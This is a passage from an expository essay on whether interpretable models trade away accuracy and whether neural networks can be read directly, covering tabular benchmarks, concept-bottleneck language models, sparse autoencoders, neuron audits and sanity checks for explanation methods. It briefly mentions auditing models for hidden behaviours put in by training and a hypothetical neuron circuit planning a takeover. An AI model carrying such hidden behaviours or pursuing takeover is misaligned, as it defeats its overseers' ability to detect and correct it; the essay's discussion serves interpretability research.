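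| Phases of a hand gesture | 9,873 | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.632 | 0.638 |

On credit risk, logistic regression beats the neural network and comes within 0.015 of XGBoost, but it is far behind on the last four tasks. The decision tree makes up most of that difference for bank customers, cars and forests, but not for gestures, where it is still 0.19 behind XGBoost. This is roughly what we would expect from the Rashomon argument. Whether somebody repays a loan depends on many things that banks don't record, so many models will do about equally well. The forest task has half a million examples, so the data can rule out far more models.

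The comparison isn't entirely fair to either kind of model. Elhadri and colleagues tuned only how long training ran for logistic regression, so it may do better in practice. But they let the decision trees grow up to 20 levels deep, which allows more than a million leaves. Billa and colleagues stopped at six levels because deeper trees typically have hundreds or thousands of nodes and are hard to interpret. A tree that needs 20 levels to perform as well as a neural network therefore does little to support Rudin's case.

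Seven datasets is also a small sample, and popular datasets may make poor benchmarks. For *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept only 51. The others were duplicates, too small, not really tabular, or unsuitable for other reasons. Their ranking also depended heavily on the effort put into the models. The top three would all have fallen below the fourth if the team had not averaged several tuned versions of each.

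*TabArena* ranks models by Elo rating, a system borrowed from chess. A 400-point lead means a model should beat the lower-rated one on about 91% of datasets. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the October 2026 standings for a larger benchmark, BeyondArena, with 142 datasets and 41 entries. Tabular foundation models hold the top places. These are neural networks trained in advance on a huge number of other tables, many of them artificial. Given a new table with some known answers, they predict the rest without further training.

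| Model | Elo rating | Average gap to the best model on each dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Leading foundation model | 1,429 | 7.8% |
| LightGBM (many trees), tuned and averaged | 1,150 | 17.4% |
| Linear model, tuned and averaged | 908 | 29.0% |
| Random forest (many trees), default settings | 873 | 26.1% |

By these ratings, the leader should beat the linear model on about 95% of datasets. The gaps are relative, so a small absolute difference can look large. For example, a model that makes ten errors in 1,000 cases has a 30% gap to one that makes seven. Complexity alone also does little to improve performance, since the random forest with default settings is much harder to read than the linear model but has a lower rating. The linear model's average rank is 31st of 41, but it finished in the top ten on some datasets.

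### The reply to Rudin, and what it leaves open

Anyone who defends step 2 can cite this leaderboard against Rudin. She claimed that there is often no significant difference in performance when transparent models were usually compared with random forests, boosted trees and ordinary neural networks. Foundation models have since overtaken all of those. In medicine, even a gap of a few per cent may mean more missed diagnoses, so following her rule could harm patients in order to give doctors a model they can read.

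Rudin can fairly answer that neither benchmark quite tests her claim, which was about variables that analysts improve over several rounds, as in the New York project. Erickson and colleagues acknowledge that they did no such work and that it could change the ranking. A defender of black boxes can reply that better variables would help a black box too, and that improving them takes time and expertise. Rudin accepts that transparent models often take more effort to build, but thinks the effort is worthwhile when the harm from a flawed decision would outweigh it.

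BeyondArena also has no additive model among its 41 entries. Its only transparent models are linear, and linear models were among the weakest in the study by Billa and colleagues. So the 29% gap exaggerates what people give up by insisting on transparency, at least if they would accept a GAM. *TabArena* is a better benchmark for estimating that loss. Erickson and colleagues included a GAM (the explainable boosting machine), and the October 2026 leaderboard that Cheng and colleagues reproduce also ranks the newest foundation models.

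Because the gap varies so much, a general verdict on step 2 is of limited use for a particular decision. Rudin proposes requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate an interpretable model is on the same task. The bank in the first row of the table would then struggle to justify a neural network, while a company that tracks hand gestures could easily justify one.

### Models with a readable last step

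Some researchers try to avoid the trade-off by building neural networks that are partly readable. Their results look excellent, but these networks are interpretable in a weaker sense than a scorecard is.

XNNTab, the model that Elhadri and colleagues propose, starts as an ordinary neural network. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, then splits the activity of the last hidden layer into separate features, and the prediction is a weighted sum of these features. To interpret each feature, a program finds the training cases that activate it strongly and looks for a short rule that describes them, such as "unmarried, aged 22 or under, and working at most 32 hours a week". On the seven tasks above, XNNTab scored at most 0.001 below the plain neural network and sometimes slightly above it.

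XNNTab's weighted sum is transparent, but it adds up features that are not, and the rules only describe those features. The rule just quoted covers only 38% of the people who strongly activate its feature, and Elhadri and colleagues acknowledge that the rules are post-hoc and sometimes incomplete. A reader who trusts them is therefore relying on step 4 again, only for pieces of the model instead of the whole. There can also be many features to interpret, since an average prediction uses about three for spam but 115 for forests.

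KernelICL, by Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, makes a different part readable. It takes a foundation model called TabICL and replaces its last stage with a weighted average of known answers:

ŷ = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ

Each y is the known answer for one training case, 0 or 1, and the weights add up to 1. Training cases that the model scores as more similar to the new case get larger weights. A doctor could look up the past patients who counted most towards a prediction.

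On 55 two-class datasets, the three versions of KernelICL had average accuracies of 82.79% to 82.88%. A version trained in the same way but with an ordinary opaque last stage reached 82.91%, at most 0.12 percentage points higher. The standard form of TabICL, which averages many runs, reached 83.33%.

At these settings, though, a person would have a lot to read. Miftachov and colleagues measure how widely the weights are spread, and in the most accurate versions a typical prediction draws on the equivalent of nearly 29% of the training cases. With 1,000 past patients, that would be almost 290 people. When they limited the model to the five most similar cases, which somebody could check, accuracy fell about 1.6 points, to 81.28%. A model that weights every training case equally gets around 70%, so the five-case version keeps most of the benefit.

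KernelICL shows a doctor exactly which earlier patients mattered, but its measure of similarity is still opaque. Before comparing two cases, a large network turns each into a list of 512 numbers, and no one has explained what the numbers mean. Miftachov and colleagues checked one diabetes dataset and found that patients the model rated as similar were especially close in blood glucose and body mass index, both major risk factors. The result is reassuring, but they produced this explanation of the similarity measure after training.

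These models are also hard to classify as either complex or transparent. Neither is simulatable in Lipton's sense, because nobody could work through the network by hand. Billa and colleagues count nearest-neighbour methods as transparent because people understand the algorithm, but those methods compute distance from the original columns. Step 2 is nearly false for these 55 datasets if KernelICL counts as interpretable. But if an interpretable model must be one whose whole calculation people can follow, KernelICL is a black box, though it does provide a useful record of its sources.

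### Images

A single pixel means nothing by itself, so a scorecard based on pixels would be useless even if it were accurate. An interpretable image model first needs larger parts that people recognise, and it usually has to learn them.

Rudin proposes a network that classifies pictures by comparing their parts. During training, it selects parts of training images as prototypes, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow. Given a new photograph, it measures how closely parts of the picture resemble each prototype and adds up the weighted similarities. The explanation shows which parts matched which prototypes, such as one bird's throat and another's. Rudin reports that such networks have been about as accurate as the black boxes they were built from. She stresses that the model uses these comparisons in its own calculation, rather than reconstructing them afterward.

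That is an advantage over a saliency map, which marks a region without showing how the network uses it. But the network also learns how to measure similarity. It may match two throats by colour, texture or lighting, and the pair of pictures doesn't show which. As with KernelICL, people can read the final sum but not how the network judged likeness. Rudin accepts this looser kind of interpretability because she thinks each field needs its own definition. A broad definition makes it easier to show that interpretable models are accurate, but it also makes it harder to say what people gain from them.

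### Language models

A table that assigns each word a fixed number of points makes a poor language model, because a word's effect depends so much on its context. Guide Labs has developed Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters that is interpretable by the company's own definition. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how they built the explanations into its training.

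They first needed names for what a text is about. From millions of documents they extracted a list of more than 33,000 concepts, ranging from broad topics such as sports to features of style such as sarcasm. Another model then labelled over a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) with these concepts. Steerling learned to predict the concepts as well as the text, and it has to pass its results through them just before it chooses a word. The score for a possible word y is

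ℓ_y = Σ φ_c(y) + ρ(y)

where φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c, and ρ(y) is a remainder that belongs to no named concept. This sum is exact, so the last step works like a very long scorecard. An engineer can also strengthen or suppress a concept and change what the model writes, without retraining it.

Steerling offers two other kinds of explanation. One measures how much each input word matters by hiding that word. For most models, a text with a hidden word is unlike their training data, which makes the result hard to interpret. Steerling was trained to fill in hidden words, so its training data included such texts. The other retrieves training texts that Steerling represents similarly to its output, though Madsen and colleagues make clear that similarity doesn't mean those texts caused the output.

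To measure how the concept layer affects performance, the team trained models with and without it across a roughly thousandfold range of computing power. The layer reduced performance slightly, and the loss did not grow with scale. Larger models also predicted the concepts better and relied less on the remainder. The concept layer makes up 4% of Steerling's parameters. On benchmarks, Steerling came within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so some of the shortfall may come from less training rather than from the concepts.

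This is strong evidence against the idea that language models must perform worse the more interpretable they are. It is much weaker evidence about the best models available. Open models with 8 billion parameters are far less capable than the leading commercial systems, so a model that comes within 10% of them is still far behind those systems. Madsen and colleagues calculate that the concept layer would make up less than 1% of a model at the largest scale, but they are extrapolating from smaller models.

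Steerling's developers say they don't claim that people can understand the entire model. The concepts explain how Steerling gets from its last internal state to a word. Most of its 8 billion parameters do the earlier work of deciding which concepts are present, and the reported concept contributions don't explain that work. A concept's name can also be incomplete. In the developers' example, a concept called "sports" might carry hidden information about gender. The model would then report the contribution of "sports" correctly, but the reader wouldn't know that gender had influenced the text.

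## Attempts to read networks directly

Steerling's developers planned its explanations before training, whereas researchers in mechanistic interpretability usually start with a trained network and try to work out what its internal parts compute. If they succeeded completely, the network would no longer be too complex to understand directly, at least for the people who did the work. The clearest success so far is with a network that can only do addition.

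### A network that adds like a clock

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm inside a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The network had learned addition modulo 113, which means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the sum is 113 or more. Hours on a clock work the same way with 12, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock.

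The network trained on about 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It memorised those first, and only much later began to get the other pairs right. Nanda and colleagues found that it was using trigonometry. It represents each number as an angle on a circle, so that adding numbers amounts to adding angles, and it does this with the identity

cos(u + v) = cos u · cos v − sin u · sin v

and a similar one for sines. For inputs a and b, it then scores every possible answer c with a sum of the form

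score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where k takes five values that emerged in training (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). For the right answer, every cosine is 1, so with equal weights the score is 5. An answer that is off by one scores about −2. A single value of k could work much less well. With k = 1, the answer that is off by one would score 0.998 against 1 for the right answer.

The team tested this account by altering the network. Removing the five frequencies reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly. This is much better evidence than matching outputs would be, because every correct method of addition gives the same answers.

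The network has more than 200,000 parameters, about ten times as many as the 20,301-parameter network counted earlier, yet people were able to understand it. It helped that addition has a short, exact rule and that the team could run the network on every possible input. They could also use Fourier analysis, which breaks a pattern into waves, to reduce the weights to five frequencies. In Lillicrap and Kording's terms, this network was easy to compress, which nobody expects of a network that writes essays.

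### Neurons with several meanings

Larger networks would be easier to read if each neuron stood for one recognisable thing. *Toy Models of Superposition* reports that some neurons do, but that such neurons seemed rare in large language models. In the best-known counterexample, a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network Google built in 2014, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call neurons like this polysemantic.

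The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. As Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains, a network with 1,000 neurons and one concept per neuron could represent at most 1,000 concepts. It can represent more if each concept is a pattern across several neurons. Here are three concepts on two neurons:

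| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Boat | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To check for a concept, a later part of the network multiplies the two neurons' values by the numbers in that concept's row and adds the results. A picture of a cat gives 1 for "cat" and −0.5 for each of the others, which a ReLU turns into zero. The network can therefore recover each concept perfectly when it appears alone. If a cat and a car appear together, the neurons' values add up to 0.5 and 0.87, and both concepts come out at half strength. If all three concepts appear, the values cancel and the network detects nothing.

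These errors matter little if the concepts are rare. If each appears independently in 1% of pictures, only about 1% of the pictures with any of them have more than one.

However, neither neuron means anything by itself. Someone who studied neuron 1 would find that it goes up for cats and down for cars and boats. They would need the whole table to make sense of this, and nobody has such a table for a real network.

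Polysemantic neurons alone don't prove superposition. The forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* quotes a glossary by Nanda on this point. Suppose a network has two neurons and only two concepts. "Cat" sets both neurons to 1, while "car" sets the first to 1 and the second to −1. Both neurons respond to both concepts, which makes them inconvenient to interpret, but the network has as many neurons as concepts, and the concepts never interfere.

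### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder, the kind of second network that XNNTab uses, tries to recover the missing table. It learns to rewrite the first network's neuron values as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In its basic form, it computes

f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁) and ĥ = W₂f + b₂

and its training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

Here h is the list of neuron values, f is the list of features, and ĥ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of h from f. The first term penalises reconstruction errors, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets their balance. For the table above, an ideal autoencoder would turn the two neuron values into three features, one each for cats, cars and boats.

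In 2023, researchers at the AI company Anthropic extracted more than 4,000 features from a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. A person rated how interpretable the neurons and features were, from 0 to 14. The median feature scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0 because the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

Changing a feature can also change what a model does. According to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries*, Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude. When the researchers strengthened it, Claude mentioned the bridge in its answers even when the bridge was irrelevant. So the feature influenced Claude's answers and was not just a label that fitted the data.

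But a sparse autoencoder is also a surrogate model. It rebuilds the neuron values only approximately, and the engineer decides how many features it has. It can produce readable features even for a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, perhaps because the text already contains the patterns. Common summary scores are often similar for these features and for ones that reflect learned computation. An engineer who finds thousands of features with sensible names therefore still has to show that the network uses them.

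### Tracing one output through a substitute

Features describe what is active inside a network but not how one feature affects another. In March 2025, Anthropic published attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features influence one another and the output. When the model is given the start of a sentence about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph has a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

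In another example TIME describes, the researchers gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude continued with a line that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the break between the lines, although the researchers had expected Claude to look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word. When they suppressed those features, Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

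TIME reports that the tool let the researchers see "in perfect HD" which parts of Claude were active. The method is less direct than that. It works like this:

1. Train a more readable substitute for part of the network. Sparse features replace the neurons, and each feature can affect all the later layers.
2. Run the original network on one text, and copy its attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words.
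3. Add correction terms wherever the substitute's internal values differ from the original's.
4. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output, and remove the weak connections.

Without the corrections, the best substitute for an 18-layer test model chose the same next token as the original only about half the time. Craven and Shavlik's trees agreed with their networks on 86% to 96% of inputs, but they chose between only two answers. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so agreeing half the time is far better than chance, but this rate is still much too low for anyone to use the substitute in place of the model.

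Step 3 guarantees that the corrected substitute gives the same output as the original on that text, so this agreement is little evidence of faithfulness. If the corrections are large, much of the computation remains unexplained. The graph also doesn't explain why the model attended to particular words, because the substitute copies the original's attention patterns. Anthropic's researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the texts they tried.

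An attribution graph is therefore a local proxy, like a LIME explanation. It improves on LIME because it uses the network's internal values as well as its outputs, and because it describes intermediate steps, which researchers can test by changing the original network. The evidence that Claude planned its rhyme comes largely from such a test. Without one, a graph is closer to a hypothesis.

### The cat-and-car neuron revisited

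If neurons are unreadable because of superposition, researchers need something like a sparse autoencoder before they can begin to read a network. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its main evidence for superposition. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability startup, and had helped write the 2020 paper that made the cat-and-car neuron famous.

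After re-examining the neuron, Cammarata concluded that it detects a V shape found in both a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a pool table's corner and a bullet train's nose also activate the neuron, while round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that the neuron fires for foxes but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which share the V shape.

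People are good at finding patterns after the fact. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* describes a hypothetical neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, all of which Italy makes. The example is meant to show that seemingly unrelated inputs can have something in common, but it also shows how easily a clever reader could invent a connection. A proposed label therefore needs to predict which new inputs will activate the neuron. The V shape does this reasonably well, since it covers pool tables as well as foxes and excludes some other animals.

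Cammarata also re-examined the one published circuit that seemed to show superposition. The circuit appeared to spread a car feature over several unrelated dog neurons, supposedly so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

The strongest evidence in the essay comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were interpretable. Cammarata kept the size and training data the same but added architectural improvements that later networks have adopted, and 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. If the original had mixed concepts because it lacked room, the new version should have mixed them too, since it was the same size. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also readable. The smaller ones used broader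 concepts, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, instead of combining unrelated concepts.

Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization" as an alternative to superposition: a neuron acquires related meanings one after another during training. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letter sequence "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might call "iy" and "do it yourself" unrelated, but someone who had followed its training would know how the second came from the first.

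### What 90% means

Cammarata's most quoted figure comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba. Roughly 90% of the model's "neuron poles" had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and about 2% to 4% were not yet understood.

A pole is one end of a neuron's range. Many current language models use neurons of the form

activation = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

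where x is the input to the layer, and g and u are two lists of weights. SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. The first factor acts as a gate that lets the second through or blocks it, and the second can be positive or negative. A neuron can therefore be strongly active in either direction, and Cammarata counts the two directions separately. A neuron that detected recipes at one end and tax law at the other would count as two poles with one job each. So the figure doesn't mean that 90% of neurons have a single meaning.

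An audit's result also depends on how weak an activation has to be before the auditor ignores it. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. An auditor must also decide what counts as one thing, for example whether related idioms in two languages do. Cammarata doesn't think a single score matters much, but added one because early readers wanted a number.

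In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, points out that the jump from 1.7% to 90% doesn't compare like with like. A fairer comparison uses the same model both times. According to Hindustan Times, the 1.7% came from GPT-2 XL, which has 307,200 neurons, and Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 of them have one main meaning. Sampling error is about four percentage points either way, so it can't explain the difference. Better tools probably explain part of it, and a looser standard may explain some too. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports Nanda's objection that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

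Better tools can change how researchers interpret a neuron. Cammarata found one that fired mostly on "pr" but also on random-looking web addresses and some Bengali text. When decoded, the addresses contained words with "pr".

### Descriptions put to the test

Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), replaces some of these judgements with measurements. It studies a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which uses only a fraction of its parts for each token. Cammarata is one of its five authors.

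They first switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time the model ran, and its average error at predicting text (the loss) rose by 2.9%. Most of what neurons do therefore happens when they are strongly active, which is useful because strong activations are also the easiest to describe. Different neurons are strongly active on different texts, so the result doesn't mean that 92% of the neurons are dispensable. A small rise in average loss can also hide a few large failures.

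Next, Tigges and colleagues traced which other neurons drive each neuron and which ones use its output, and grouped its activations by the function they served. Most neurons had one function, or one that mattered far more than the rest, but they say that some really are polysemantic.

They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron they tested, and checked what another model could do with it:

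| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Decide whether the neuron will fire in a passage, compared with random text | 95% accuracy |
| Simulate the neuron's strong activations, token by token, after switching it off | Repairs 73% of the damage that could be repaired |
| Write text that activates the neuron | Stronger activation than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text |

The first test is fairly easy to pass. If a neuron responded to Colorado and Utah, the description "Colorado" would still do well against random text, because hardly any random passage mentions either state. The simulation is harder, because the description has to supply values that the rest of the model can use. Like the test that Nanda and colleagues applied to the addition network, it changes the network according to the explanation and measures the effect. The explanation replaced almost everything in the addition network,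 but here it replaces only one neuron and still leaves about a quarter of the repairable damage.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at another company, Anthropic, reached compatible results with a different approach in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They examined what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what makes it fire. Each neuron adds a fixed pattern, multiplied by its activation, to the model's running total. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" when the text concerns a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper, and also when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. The two subjects are unrelated, so a description based on the inputs would make the neuron look polysemantic. An automated description of when it activates doesn't mention the name "John".

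Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons tend to represent related concepts. Someone reading the network can therefore recognise the pieces of a fact but can't expect to find them all in one place.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on practical tasks. They picked neurons that should respond to harmful text and used them as detectors. These neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that training had put into a model. These uses don't require understanding the whole network.

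### From neurons to the whole network

The sharpest objections to Cammarata's essay concern how much readable neurons would explain. Chris Potts of Stanford University, one of several sceptics covered in *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of *MIT Technology Review*'s reporting, thinks the essay is little more than a hunch and makes the underlying problems no easier. Potts doesn't dismiss the field, and in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) described its pace of innovation as incredible. The criticism was stronger in October, before the November papers tested some, but not all, of the essay's claims. The claims about the retrained image networks in particular still rest on the essay.

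Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, because a neuron's main job is only part of what it does, and a list of jobs doesn't explain how neurons work together in circuits.

Head Topics attributes the point about circuits to Nanda, and Hindustan Times gives an example of Nanda's worry. A neuron that recognises pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron that recognises socks. The example is deliberately silly, but the number of combinations is a real problem. GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons form about 47 billion pairs, not counting groups of three or more. Most pairs presumably don't matter, but researchers still have to identify the ones that do, and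 finding small circuits can be computationally hard in the worst case.

Some concepts may also have no neuron of their own. Goodfire, Cammarata's own company, argues in *the world inside neural networks* that concepts can lie along curved shapes in the space of a network's activations, and that tools that assume straight lines fail in such cases. The addition network is a simple case. It represents numbers as points on circles, which someone naming its neurons one at a time could easily miss.

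Cammarata accepts much of this. *Media Monitor* reports him as saying that some people have taken his claims too far, that the finding is not a full solution, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. The essay calls itself a working hypothesis and describes the idea that studying neurons directly might be most of what researchers need as "highly speculative". Cammarata does see reason for optimism about large models, because their neurons are more specialised and each one that researchers understand narrows down what its neighbours could be doing.

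A description of a network that works on ordinary text may not hold in situations nobody has foreseen. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that one original aim of this research was to anticipate harmful behaviour in such situations. Nanda and colleagues could rule out such a failure of their description of the addition network by checking all 12,769 inputs, but nobody can check every input to a language model.

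Researchers can understand many of a language model's parts, and they can sometimes explain a single output well enough to predict what an intervention will do. The addition network is the only one of these examples that they understand nearly completely. Step 1 is too strong if it means that no part of a large network can be understood, but it still holds as a claim about what a person can follow from input to output. Better descriptions of neurons wouldn't necessarily change that. GPT-2 XL is tiny by current standards, yet ten words for each of its neurons would come to about 3 million words, roughly five times the length of *War and Peace*.

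Cammarata expects AI agents to do much of the reading. An agent could search millions of descriptions for the few relevant to a user's question, but the short account of the network it gives the user would be another post-hoc explanation. This explanation could be much better than a list of LIME scores, because the agent can check it against the network's internals. The user would still need evidence that the agent had checked it correctly.

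## Tests of explanations against known answers

An explanation of a real black box is hard to check because nobody has the correct explanation to compare it with. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that if people knew which inputs mattered to a network, they would not need a method for estimating this. Judging by eye is risky, since a map that highlights the bird in a photograph looks sensible whether or not the network used the bird.

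Researchers therefore create tests in which they know part of the answer, for instance that a network has learned nothing or that it relies on a mark they added to its training images. These tests are better at exposing bad methods than at confirming good ones. *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* (Löfström, Hammar and Johansson, 2022) reviewed fifteen surveys and found no threshold at which an explanation counts as good enough. Step 4 is the claim that proxies explain networks "well enough", but the field has no agreed meaning for that phrase.

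### Networks with random weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and checked whether its saliency maps changed. A network with random weights has learned nothing about birds, so if its map of a bird looks the same as the trained network's, the map can't depend on what the trained network learned. The researchers used Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. They randomised the network in 17 stages, starting at the output, and computed new maps after each one.

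The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when parts of the network were random. Grad-CAM highlights broad regions using gradients at the last layer that keeps track of positions in the picture. The maps from Guided Backprop, which computes a gradient but discards negative values at every ReLU unit on the way back, didn't change however much of the network was random. Neither did the maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM and Guided Backprop maps.

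A second test used networks trained on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of these labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, even though the network had not learned to recognise digits.

Integrated Gradients and a simpler method, which multiplies each pixel's value by its slope, gave mixed results. The outline of the bird stayed visible after several stages, but the signs of the scores were soon unrelated to the original ones. For example, suppose an image has four pixels with values 0, 0, 5 and 5, so that the last two are a bright object on a black background. With slopes of 3, −1, 2 and −4, the products are 0, 0, 10 and −20. With random slopes of −2, 4, −3 and 1, they are 0, 0, −15 and 5. Both maps show the object because multiplying by zero removes the background whatever the slopes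 are.

Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a standard image filter that uses no neural network. Some maps looked strikingly similar to the filter's output. A person who expects the network to rely on the bird could easily take the bird's edges as confirmation.

Passing this test is only weak evidence of faithfulness, since a method that used the weights just to seed a random number generator would pass with meaningless scores. Failing it may also be weaker evidence against a method than it first appeared. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result depends on the task, and uses images that contain two objects, only one of which determines the label. On these images, plain gradients and Guided Backprop both highlighted the right object and produced different maps for a random network, so both passed. An ordinary photograph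 usually has one obvious thing to highlight, so a method may seem to depend less on the network than it does.

Researchers still use the test. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it among the tests of fidelity, along with later versions that average over noisy inputs. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of an image classifier. Plain saliency maps then had a similarity of at most 0.42 to the originals on three measures. SplitLRP maps hardly changed, scoring about 0.99 and 1.00 on two of those measures. Sarpong and Commey recommend that anyone who publishes attribution scores report at least one check with random weights or shuffled labels.

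### Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained the autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. Another language model described each feature, then tried to use that description to recognise words that activate it.

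For the larger models, this score was often similar whether the weights were trained or random. It was much lower for a control in which a word got a new random representation every time it appeared. Despite the similar scores, features from random networks mostly responded to one word or a few, while those from the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range. A feature that responds only to the word "Tuesday" gets a high score because it is easy to describe, but it can be found in an untrained network too.

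In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial data from known features. Each data point was a list of 100 numbers that combined about 20 of 3,200 possible features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, four types of autoencoder each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. But three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

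The researchers then trained autoencoders on real language models, but fixed some of the autoencoders' parts at random values or kept them close to random starting points. These handicapped versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. Editing the model's behaviour through the features worked about equally well, scoring 0.73 with the handicapped versions and 0.72 with the fully trained ones. In this test, editing therefore did not distinguish learned features from nearly random ones, although it seems like strong evidence because it changes the network.

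### Removing the important pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues wanted to know whether the pixels that a method ranks highest matter to the network. One test is to delete those pixels and measure how far the network's accuracy falls, but it may fall simply because the network has never seen pictures with missing pixels. When they deleted 90% of the pixels at random, the accuracy of an ImageNet classifier fell from 76.68% to about 0.5%. A new network trained on pictures with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%, so most of the fall had come from the unfamiliar damage rather than from lost information.

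Their method, remove-and-retrain or ROAR, therefore works like this:

1. Use the explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked share of each image with a constant colour.
3. Train a new network on the damaged images, and measure its accuracy on the damaged test images.

If a ranking of inputs by importance is good, deleting the top-ranked inputs should greatly reduce the model's accuracy. The first test used artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which were informative. The worst possible ranking puts the 12 useless inputs first. Without retraining, deleting inputs in this order reduced accuracy quickly, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until the useless inputs were gone.

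On ImageNet, they trained five new networks for each ranking and level of damage. Average accuracies after removing the top 90% of pixels were:

| How the pixels were ranked | Accuracy of the new networks |
|---|---|
| At random | 63.5% |
| By an edge detector | 65.9% |
| Plain gradients | 66.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2% |
| Guided Backprop | 70.4% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1% |
| VarGrad | 10.4% |

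Three well-known methods did worse than a random ranking. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better. Both compute gradients for many noisy copies of the picture. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squares of the gradients, while VarGrad measures how much the gradients vary. The results were similar on photographs of birds and food.

These scores may depend more on the shape of the deleted areas than on the network. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, revised 2026), Song, Cha and Seo compared two ways of deleting pixels that use no information about any network. A retrained network was right 71% of the time after they deleted half the pixels of bird photographs at random, but 28% of the time after they deleted a single random rectangle of the same area. Scattered deletions leave neighbouring pixels from which a network can guess what is missing, while a rectangle may hide the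 whole bird.

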